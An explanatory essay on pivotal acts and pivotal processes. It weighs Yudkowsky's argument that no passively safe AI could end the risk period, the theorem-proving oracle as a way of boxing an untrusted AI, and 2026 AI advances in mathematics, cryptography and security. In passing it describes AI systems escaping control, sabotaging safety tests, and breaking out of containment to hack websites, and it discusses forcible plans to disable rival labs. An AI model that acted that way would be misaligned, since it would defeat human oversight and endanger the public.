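# Pivotal acts and pivotal processes: why some safety outcomes may require dangerously capable AI

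## What pivotal acts, outcomes and processes are

A pivotal act is one action by one actor that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's odds of surviving advanced artificial intelligence. People usually imagine a developer using a very capable AI to do something drastic, such as disabling the specialised chips that any rival would need to build a dangerous AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He explained it in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, dates the entry to 2015. Raemon recalls first hearing the term in 2020, and hearing it far more often after MIRI published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021.

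Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, added two companion terms in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A pivotal outcome is the safer state of the world, however it comes about and whoever causes it. A pivotal process is a series of actions by many institutions or states that together produce such an outcome.

### Why one careful developer does not make the world safe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In this debate, the term often also implies that the AI could change the world's course by itself. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it does not. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but it threatens everyone once the system has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let it, or someone using it, cause a catastrophe if misdirected.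 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes how a misaligned system with such capabilities could plausibly drive humanity extinct. The system might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

Critch starts from a premise in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that if the first group to build AGI makes it safe but other projects continue, one of them will probably eventually build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. He accepts this premise but rejects the conclusion some people draw from it, that the first group should shut the others down by force.

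The risk period runs from the first AI able to cause a global catastrophe until there is lasting protection against such AIs. How soon other developers also have such an AI depends on how fast they catch up with the leader, which currently takes months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in its index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the lag for cyber skills was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. All these figures come from a period in which no model could destroy humanity, and a developer whose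 AI speeds up its own research might pull further ahead. But the figures cover only open-weight models, and a competing company with a closed model may be closer to the leader.

At least one leading developer now builds its safety policy around this problem. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, but it dropped that commitment in the third version of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if the careful ones stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In *We Must Pace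 the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists three steps for slowing the field and commits the company to the first, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second depends on the other AI companies in democratic countries, and the third depends on governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei starts from the same diagnosis as Yudkowsky but proposes coordination rather than a pivotal act.

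### The terms in one picture

In a village of thatched cottages, a kitchen fire in any one of them can spread to all the others, so a household that watches its own stove is still in danger. The pivotal outcome is a village in which fire cannot spread. One resident could bring that about overnight by bulldozing firebreaks through everybody's gardens, which would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, the council could rewrite the building code, insurers could charge less to insure slate roofs, and households could replace their thatch over several summers. This would lead to the same outcome, although no single step would be enough.

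The bulldozer is a dangerous capability because it can flatten houses as well as hedges. A teaspoon is passively safe, meaning it is safe because it can't do great harm, whatever its owner wants. Digging the firebreaks with a teaspoon would be like a weak pivotal act, a hypothetical pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Yudkowsky holds that no such act exists. A resident with enough power to impose a decision on every other household would have a decisive strategic advantage.

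In a negotiation, the disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. If the households bargain over who pays for the slate and can't agree, each is left with a thatched roof and the old risk of fire. A household at the far end of the lane loses less by walking away than one in the middle, so it can hold out for better terms. Verification means checking that a party, or an AI system, is doing what the parties agreed, as the village inspector does by climbing a ladder to look at the roofs.

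The analogy understates the real danger in one respect, because a village can lose a cottage and learn from the loss. According to the treaty proposal, the hardest alignment problems are expected to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure.

Critch distinguishes pivotal acts from pivotal processes with a more technical example. In it, the whole internet becomes far more secure and includes a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic-pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. A single institution imposing this system on the world would be a pivotal act, whereas several states and companies each designing, building or installing part of it would be a pivotal process. Critch asks readers to assume that such a system would make the world safe enough, because the example concerns only how an outcome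 comes about.

### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Unlike Critch's definition, this one sets no limit on the number of actors, but it is much stricter about the effect. The time span excludes actions that only improve the next decade, leaving those that change whether humanity has a long future and what that future contains.

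Arbital presents this as a guarded definition, meaning that its users should refuse to stretch it. Yudkowsky expected that when somebody showed a favourite project to matter less than its supporters thought, the supporters would be tempted to answer that it could still be relevant indirectly. One of the examples is an AI confined so that it can only output proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a device might be very safe, and it might advance mathematics, which helps with alignment research, but it would be one of a great many contributions to a large common pool. Nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. If somebody did, according to the entry, MIRI would make the device a high-priority avenue of research.

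Yudkowsky also had grant applications in mind. A funder worried about extinction offers money for "AI safety", and researchers propose papers on unemployed truck drivers because they know they can finish them. They can then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an arms race harder to prevent. Even if each of these claims is true, the effect on humanity's survival would be tiny compared with the effects of other causes.

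One example that does qualify involves an AI with narrow limits on what it may think about. It builds a machine that scans human brains and runs them as software. The AI's operators use the machine to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the act does not save the world by itself. It qualifies because it replaces a rushed effort that has no lead over anyone else's with an unhurried one that could last for centuries of working time, and because no other source of such researchers exists.

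The entry's other candidates include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are markedly smarter than anyone alive, and preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising, even temporarily. It lists a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, are not pivotal, because neither would resolve the alignment problem.

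The entry's main analogy is a deck of cards. The deck holds many ordinary cards, which stand for chess programs, voice assistants and the like, and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good one and a black ace a disastrous one. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace, or some other card that ends the game, turns up. A harmless product that will come first or sell better therefore does not answer the worry about aces, because the deal continues after it. Removing an ordinary card or dealing one percent more slowly changes nothing important. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

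Originally, "pivotal" covered disasters too. An AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event because it would also make a large difference a billion years later. This left researchers without a clear word for the good events. They also often asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, and the broad definition made that question less useful because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In November 2021 a colleague revised the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant only a good event, "existential catastrophe" a bad one, and "astronomically significant event" either.

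The wider category is still useful for describing an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky describes an advanced agent as one with enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event of either kind, so the same threshold applies whether the event is a rescue or a disaster. For anyone who wants to build a deliberately limited AI, the central question is then which pivotal act it could perform while leaving other things alone, so that the limits make it much safer. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe, but nobody can use the rock to carry out a pivotal act.

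### Two uses of the term

Many people now use "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean using an AGI to stop all rival AI projects, by force if necessary. Critch attacks this version and lists methods such as hacking into competitors' systems and sending out tiny robots to destroy their hardware. Critch reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously recommended such things. Mayer (2023) complains in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many people take the term to mean a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI.

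The two uses overlap, but each covers cases that the other leaves out. Copying fifty researchers into software is one of Arbital's own examples of a pivotal act, but it doesn't qualify in the narrow sense because it stops no rival. If a developer's AI destroyed every advanced chip outside the developer's own buildings, and the rest of the world needed six years to rebuild, that would be a pivotal act in the narrow sense. It would not yet be clear whether it was also one in Yudkowsky's sense, because if the six years passed without progress on alignment, the act would only have delayed the same danger.

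Raemon objected to stretching the term this way to cover anything that delays AGI "for a few years or decades". A commenter on the post supplied the missing condition. A six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives that long; otherwise, the delay has to last as long as the alignment work takes. Someone who knows only the narrow sense of the term would wrongly think that burning the chips was enough to save the world.

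The confusion also does harm in the other direction. A reader persuaded by Critch that AI companies should not plan to sabotage one another may then dismiss all pivotal acts, including enhancing human intelligence, even though the argument about sabotage does not apply to it.

### The dispute over the dividing line

An act becomes pivotal somewhere between 51 and 90 percent red aces, but Arbital doesn't give an exact threshold. Yudkowsky grants that this kind of sorting would be unnecessary if people could put solid numbers on what each intervention achieves, but he thinks it unlikely that they can.

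One commenter on Raemon's post wanted to drop the concept because it creates "an artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions" and leads people to look for heroic feats. The commenter argued that most of a nuclear power plant's safety comes from many layers of defence that keep failures from spreading, even though an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. AI might similarly become safer through steady pressures, such as developers finding that aligned systems perform better, without any event that people would recognise as decisive at the time. The commenter did not claim that this particular pressure would be enough.

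Another commenter replied that rules of thumb about complex systems are too general to decide a particular case, so the small impact of earlier technologies is no reason to expect the same of AGI. The commenter argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth trend leads to a good future unless somebody takes major, deliberate action. On this view, concrete plans look harder than vague ones only because their difficulties are visible.

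Much of that reply depends on the words "by default". If catastrophe is close to certain, modest efforts leave it close to certain, and only a very large change is worth much. If the odds are nearer to even, the same efforts might change the probability of catastrophe by several percentage points, which makes it harder to defend a sharp line between pivotal and merely useful acts.

A further comment advised people who dislike the concept to stop using it rather than dilute it. According to the comment, the concept is valuable because it requires any plan to somehow end the risk period, and many helpful-sounding plans would not end it even if people carried out all of them. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan aims for, but still did not believe that many small changes generally fail to add up.

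## The argument that no safe, weak AI could do the job

Yudkowsky argues that no AI too weak to hurt anyone could end the risk period. He set out the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI now hosts a version that replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use". Much of the reasoning had already come up in September 2021, when Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in the first of the conversations MIRI published.

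Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out the protective task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so the argument does not assume that an AI must be perfectly safe.

### The premises

Points 4 to 9 of the list, together with the 2021 conversation, give an argument with five premises:

1. Dangerous AI spreads. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. In the conversation, Yudkowsky expected that at best only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years.
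2. A harmless system does not stop the other developers. Someone else will build a stronger one.
3. Stopping them takes great power, because the action has to prevent every other dangerous AGI, including those of developers who do not want to stop.
4. If people could do this unaided, they could do it now. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so the AI must do something that people could not have worked out for themselves.
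5. An AI that capable operates where a mistake is fatal. It could kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and only its design keeps it from doing so.

Developers therefore cannot rely on an AI's weakness to keep it safe. Yudkowsky compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. Developers also can't rehearse an act like destroying the world's AI chips, if only because other people would notice the first failed attempt.

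The second premise describes what Yudkowsky has called the safe-but-useless trade-off. He argues that when people suggest using AI only for some task that seems safe, the task sometimes turns out to need powerful thinking that is not passively safe. More often, he says, the task is safe, but doing it would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He gives the example of a sponge, which is very safe but would not delay Facebook. He says much the same about having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter.

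Arbital gives Google Maps as another example of a safe system that is no use for a pivotal act, though it might shorten researchers' commutes.

### Three thresholds

The argument is easier to examine if we treat capability as a single number for now. Let H be the highest capability people can reach unaided, P the lowest capability that suffices for the protective task, and D the lowest capability at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe.

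An AI can do the job and still be passively safe only if its capability is at least P, the level the job requires, and below D, the level at which passive safety ends. This range, the safe window, exists only if P is below D. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if P is at or above D. P must also be above H, the level humans can reach without the AI, since otherwise nobody would need it.

If the task is beyond human ability, then P is above H. But P could still be below D if danger begins well above the human level, and a safe AI could then do the task. The argument therefore also needs a claim about where danger begins. Yudkowsky holds that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat, because it could probably escape their control if they merely read its outputs. In 2021 he thought that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would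 probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He thought the protective task would require still more ability, because the AI would have to be noticeably better than a human at molecular-scale engineering.

Two imagined cases show what difference the thresholds make. In both, H is 50 and D is 80.

In the first case, two rival governments would stop building more powerful AI if each could check what the other's data centres were doing. This requires a tamper-proof sensor that no engineer has managed to design, but that an AI with a capability of 60 can. If that AI is misaligned, the worst it can do is provide a flawed sensor, and engineers from both countries can attack the sensor on a test bench before anyone relies on it. P is 60, so any system with a capability of at least 60 but below 80 is both useful and passively safe.

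In the second case, neither government will stop, so the only thing that works is destroying the chips. This takes tiny self-copying machines that can find every advanced chip on Earth, and designing them requires a capability of 90. An AI that can design these machines can also design ones that seek out people. A system at 70 is safe but can't do the job, and one at 85 is already dangerous but still can't. A system at 90 is useful only if its developers have aligned it. The two cases differ only in P, which depends on what the governments are willing to do.

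The thresholds also determine how much time there is to act. Suppose AI gains ten points a year and the closest rival trails the leader by six months. In the sensor case, the leader reaches 60 two years before it reaches 80, and the rival reaches 80 six months after that, so the governments have two and a half years to install the sensors. In general, the time available is the rival's lag plus (D − P) divided by the yearly gain. In the chip case this comes to minus six months, so a careless rival could destroy the world six months before the leader could prevent it, even if the leader had completely solved alignment. It therefore makes sense to look for the least demanding act that would work, both because the AI it requires is easier to align and because that AI arrives sooner.

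### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is building self-replicating, molecule-sized machines that spread through the open air and melt all GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knows of is far outside what is politically acceptable. When people are outraged, he can answer that the example is "just a mild overestimate" of the power the real act would need.

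Apart from the practical problems of disabling hardware, he doesn't want to do it because the machines would meet countless complicated situations in the open world, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. In 2021 he told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, and said it was just as unacceptable politically but would need a system that was easier to align.

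Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, asking how each would help with a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail because the system either can't do anything so powerful or is no longer easy to align.

Critch was not sure whether the passage advocated burning other people's GPUs. In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky explained that he had used the phrase to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He thought Critch's example, a worldwide network of pulse emitters that shut down rogue AI, sounded milder only because it was vague. Critch had not specified who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, or what would happen to countries that refused.

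Because the example is an overestimate, it shows only that P is no higher than the capability needed to burn the GPUs. To close the safe window, Yudkowsky needs a lower limit on P, showing that nothing weaker than D would be enough. For that, he relies on the overestimate being "mild", but nobody else can check how mild it is because he doesn't disclose the easier act.

### How well the premises hold

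*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, on Yudkowsky's list. They are few and anonymous, and some of them responded to short summaries rather than the original text. But they work on alignment and accept much of the list, so their limited agreement with points 4 to 9 is notable. Of these, they broadly agreed only with point 8, that abilities learned for one purpose carry over to others. The necessity of a pivotal act was among the points they rejected most, and they were divided on the other four.

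The first premise, that dangerous AI spreads quickly, fits the record so far, since the best open-weight models trail the leading models by months. The DeepMind researchers were less sure that the world could not refrain from building dangerous AI. One thought that cooperation between Western labs was feasible and might be enough to end the most dangerous period, or at least to gain time. Yudkowsky thinks that restraint by all the powerful actors only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. He may be right, but a delay is still very useful if people use it well.

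The disagreement over the second premise is about systems more capable than a sponge but less capable than a superintelligence, such as a narrow AI that helps people cooperate. One DeepMind researcher thought that such systems could be decisive. Two others rejected Yudkowsky's claim "more on principle", saying that the field should work out how to reduce the risk with somewhat narrow systems. They described this as a problem to be solved, so their objection depends on future research succeeding and does not provide a counterexample.

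How powerful an AI the task requires depends on what counts as success. Three of the four published comments on point 7, the claim that no weak pivotal acts exist, express qualified agreement. One agrees if a pivotal act means a discrete, powerful action that overturns the whole situation, and another agrees if the standard is to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. The third adds caveats about cooperation. A lower standard, such as ending the period of acute risk, might require a much weaker system.

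The argument also depends on how many actors do the work. Critch quotes the same point and agrees with it, but takes it as a reason for no single actor to attempt a pivotal act. If many institutions each do part of the work, or if AI reduces the danger through many smaller contributions, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects, then perhaps no single system needs a capability of P.

#### Whether people could already do it

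The fourth premise, that people would already be able to act if they could do so without AI, treats H as a limit on skill. But people could do some of what they can't do now if they wanted to. Governments don't need AI to close the factories that make advanced chips. They don't believe the danger justifies it, but new evidence might change that. One of the DeepMind researchers considered a worldwide agreement not to build AGI very hard and unlikely, but observed that extreme things can happen in global politics in extreme enough circumstances. In the model, more political will lowers P because it leaves less for the AI to do. With enough political will, P falls below H and the job needs no AI.

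Ngo suggested in 2021 that AI might help to produce demonstrations, proofs or arguments about the coming danger that would scare the most important decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst domain to try to align. This is a good objection to an AI that sets out to persuade people, but a weaker one to demonstrations. If researchers catch a system sabotaging its own safety tests, the system doesn't need to be good at persuasion, because the incident itself is the evidence and other laboratories can try to reproduce it.

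Ngo also suggested monitoring all AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky answered that any monitoring that countries would actually accept could not prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He also asked why, if such monitoring was possible, people were not already doing it, since the AI seemed to contribute so little. The imagined sensor is one possible reply, because in that example countries are willing but lack a piece of technology. Nobody has shown that missing technology is the real obstacle.

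Ngo and Yudkowsky left this premise, the most political of them, largely unexamined. Ngo said that he, and probably Yudkowsky too, had more to offer on how minds work than on geopolitics.

#### What the failed search shows

Yudkowsky states flatly that no weak pivotal act exists, and he notes that people have looked for one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a weak act would be to become public if it existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a weak act is as likely to exist as not. If an existing act had a 60 percent chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none lowers the probability that one exists from 50 percent to about 29 percent. If the chance was only 20 percent, the probability falls to about 44 percent. The lower chance may be more realistic, because anyone who thought of such an act might have good reasons not to publish it. Yudkowsky doesn't disclose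 the act he prefers, although that one is not weak.

In addition to the search, he sees no reason why a weak act should exist, because preventing every other AGI takes a lot of power and a system with that much power is not passively safe. This argument repeats the third and fifth premises, so it is only as strong as they are.

#### Whether capability is one number

Dropping the assumption that capability lies on a single scale weakens the fifth premise more than the others. A real system can be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another. The premise then depends on whether the abilities the task requires are enough to cause a catastrophe, or come with others that are.

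Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could, in principle, have some abilities without others. In 2021 he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He thought developers in that world would have a plausible, though not certain, way to reach safety. They could try to build an AI mathematician with a shallow understanding, which would find the proof through self-play, a vast memory and very deep search. But he objects that nobody has named a pivotal act that needs only this kind of ability.

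He expects an AI that gains one of the abilities that would matter to gain the others too. He compares this to a system that learns to drive red cars. Someone who knew enough could perhaps build one that was unable to drive blue cars, but the first system that training produces will drive both. He thought an AI that could design molecular machines without being superhuman at manipulating people might be possible, but would not arise by default. Evidence from existing systems can support or weaken that expectation.

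Yudkowsky also doubts that it helps to have the AI write a plan and let people carry it out. A one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world is perfectly safe. Producing a plan that people could follow but could not have devised, however, takes a deep understanding of the real world. He thinks the danger lies in that thinking, regardless of who carries out the plan.

Two of the DeepMind comments reject this argument. One suggests that some engineering solutions may not need a system with much general-purpose agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals across many domains. The other says that people could end the acute risk by cooperating or using narrow AI, without any system having dangerous capabilities. Neither describes a particular act, so they leave Yudkowsky's challenge to name one unanswered.

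D may also be too high, because the model counts only what a misaligned system could do. In the talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. If so, people could misuse an obedient system to cause a catastrophe at a capability level too low for a misaligned system to cause one on its own. That would lower the upper limit of the safe window, and better alignment would not raise it again.

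The DeepMind researchers list several questions behind their disagreements, including whether systems will become useful for alignment or cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception. This question compares P with D for one pair of abilities. Researchers can test it as systems improve, but they can't test the general claim that no weak pivotal act exists.

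## Whether useful and dangerous abilities can be separated

There could also be a safe window if an AI were superhuman in one harmless field and weak in all the others. Mathematics is the usual candidate, because a theorem seems unable to hurt anyone and a computer can check a proof regardless of its source. Developers could try to build an AI that lacks dangerous abilities, confine an AI that may have them, or train it to refuse to use them, but only an AI that lacks them is passively safe.

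### Red cars and blue cars

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training can produce one ability without also producing related ones. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars but not blue ones. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its performance, would find ways of steering, braking and judging distances that work equally well in a car of either colour. Yudkowsky allowed that developers might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the skills to drive them.

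This is an easy case because colour makes no difference to driving. Proving theorems and manipulating people seem much less alike. Yudkowsky replied that when people prove theorems they reuse the thinking they apply to stone handaxes and to one another, so skill at one might carry over to the others. He argued that someone who doesn't know what two tasks have in common will predictably overestimate how easily they can be separated. People design cars without having a part of the brain for car design, which he took as a hint that tasks are often hard to separate. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In an earlier debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 handled a wider range of tasks, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued for in that debate.

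Yudkowsky admitted that he had struggled to explain what the tasks share, which left Ngo to correct for a bias without knowing its size. Ngo thought scientific ability and ambition might go together in humans only because of our history. Our ancestors constantly had to survive and compete, and evolution hardly selected them for science, so human scientists have ambitions that an AI trained on science might never acquire. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a fair amount of reasoning without seeming to pursue goals. Yudkowsky agreed that, in a broad sense, an AI with Einstein's ability at science is easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. They disagreed about how far developers could improve an AI's scientific ability before it also became able to take over the world.

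### The theorem-proving oracle

Arbital's thought experiment, now hosted on LessWrong, instead confines the AI and restricts its output. Nobody trusts the AI, which may be arbitrarily clever and hostile. The device is called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, after the axioms on which most of mathematics rests. In a dialogue, two characters, Alice and Bob, consider ways the AI might break out. They end with a box that reveals only whether a machine accepted the AI's proof of each theorem. The machine then destroys the proof, so the AI can't hide anything in it to influence a reader.

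Such an oracle could still mislead people by withholding a proof it had found, but it could not get a false theorem past a sound proof checker. If people submit 1,000 theorems chosen in advance, the AI controls at most 1,000 yes-or-no answers, about 125 bytes, and every yes is true. It is hard to see how the AI could take over the world with so little output.

Ngo similarly asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence ruled out an unconfined AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined training one AI to set problems and another to solve them, until the solver far surpassed people at proving theorems but still had no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said his picture ruled out very little. He expected disaster because people would have to do dangerous things correctly on the first attempt, before easier and more dangerous technology spread.

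Yudkowsky said that if an AI that only proved theorems could carry out a pivotal act, without having to explain the theorems to people, this would become "the obvious line of research to pursue". He thought humanity would still be in danger, and he would not know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. The condition about explaining matters because explaining well requires modelling the audience, and he counted detailed modelling of human psychology among the most dangerous things an AI could do. Nobody in the conversation could name a suitable act, and the Arbital entry doesn't name one either.

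### What the mathematics of 2026 tests

In 2021, whether useful and dangerous abilities could be separated was a question about hypothetical AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known geometry problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on open problems (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

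On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

Mathematicians checked the proof in a way that closely resembled Arbital's oracle. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. They then exported the raw proof as inert data, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere, and ran several proof checkers on it, including some from outside contributors that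 used different programming languages. The communities certified the proof a day after its release.

For now, people know little more than that the hypothesis is provable. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. The comparison with a boxed AI fails in one important respect, because Claude had a computer to use and Alpöge worked with it for weeks.

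The proof has not shortened the risk period or made any developer unable to build a dangerous AI. Arbital had already listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the events that would not be pivotal. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about theorem proving only a little, because mathematicians picked these problems for being famous or interesting. Nobody asked an AI for a theorem that would help to stop dangerous AI, since nobody knows what it would state. If the useful theorems were ever too hard to prove, that obstacle is now much smaller, so it is worth looking again for a way to use theorem proving.

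#### Warning sign or good news

Yudkowsky nonetheless took the proof as a very bad sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling it the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He was concerned about the method, and argued that whatever made AI this good at proofs should make it very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Uranium at that level isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

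This partly fills a gap in the red-car analogy as it stood in 2021. Perhaps the feature two tasks need to share is a reliable test of success. A proof either passes the checker or fails, and a training process can use that signal millions of times. An attempt to break into a computer also either works or fails.

Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a real separation of abilities, but such an AI could still be dangerous, because hacking and AI research both depend heavily on coding.

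In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same event. He considers it lucky that superhuman research arrived before what he calls broad real-world autonomy. Claude worked on an extremely hard problem without, for example, breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider takes this as evidence that a safe window exists, at least for research that might help with alignment. One commenter asked how research differed from real-world autonomy, which is a good question because Snider himself praises Claude as something you can leave alone on your computer for weeks.

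His example also shows how Claude behaved, and is little evidence of what it could have done. Other systems behaved worse in the same year. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists used to say they would worry if AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, or if AI solved Millennium Problems. By mid-September both had happened. Any lead the mathematics had over the breakouts and hacking was too short for a cautious developer to have relied on.

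Forecasts would not have helped much either. Mowshowitz reports that in July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. A developer who planned to stop training shortly before a particular ability appeared would need far better predictions.

### When mathematics is itself the threat

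Cryptography is the field where mathematical skill is most directly dangerous. It protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on computations that nobody knows how to do quickly. A mathematician who finds a fast way to do one of these computations has also found a way to break the protection that relies on it, regardless of why they were looking.

AI has now contributed to such discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two. One seriously weakened a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

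Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced more serious findings on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. They promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. The companies don't specify in their statement how much of the work the models did. Still, two competitors reached such results independently within months, so one company's caution would not have prevented the ability from emerging.

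Because the companies withheld the methods, the public learned only that a weakness exists, which is roughly what Arbital's oracle would have revealed. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they urge everyone else to hurry too. Bare facts about what is provable can therefore help defenders, although attackers can also learn from them where a search might succeed.

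The example also shows that the oracle's box, which protects the operators from the AI, does not stop them from using the AI to harm others. Suppose a secret key has 256 binary digits, all determined by a public key that anyone can see. "The first digit of the secret key is 1" is then a mathematical statement like any other. If the oracle were powerful enough to work out the key, an operator could submit 256 such statements, all chosen in advance, and read the key off the answers. Nielsen raised this problem about obedient systems, and it arises even with an AI that can only answer yes or no.

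Skill at breaking codes can also strengthen cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could not be a better time for AI to acquire this skill, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. If the new ones survive AI attacks, people will have better reason to trust them. Green makes an exception for the case in which AI undermines every hard problem that cryptography could be based on. Defenders would then have no secure algorithms to switch to.

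### Finding flaws to repair or to exploit

Computer security is a larger example, with more data. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes as a general-purpose language model with frontier cybersecurity abilities. By that account, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

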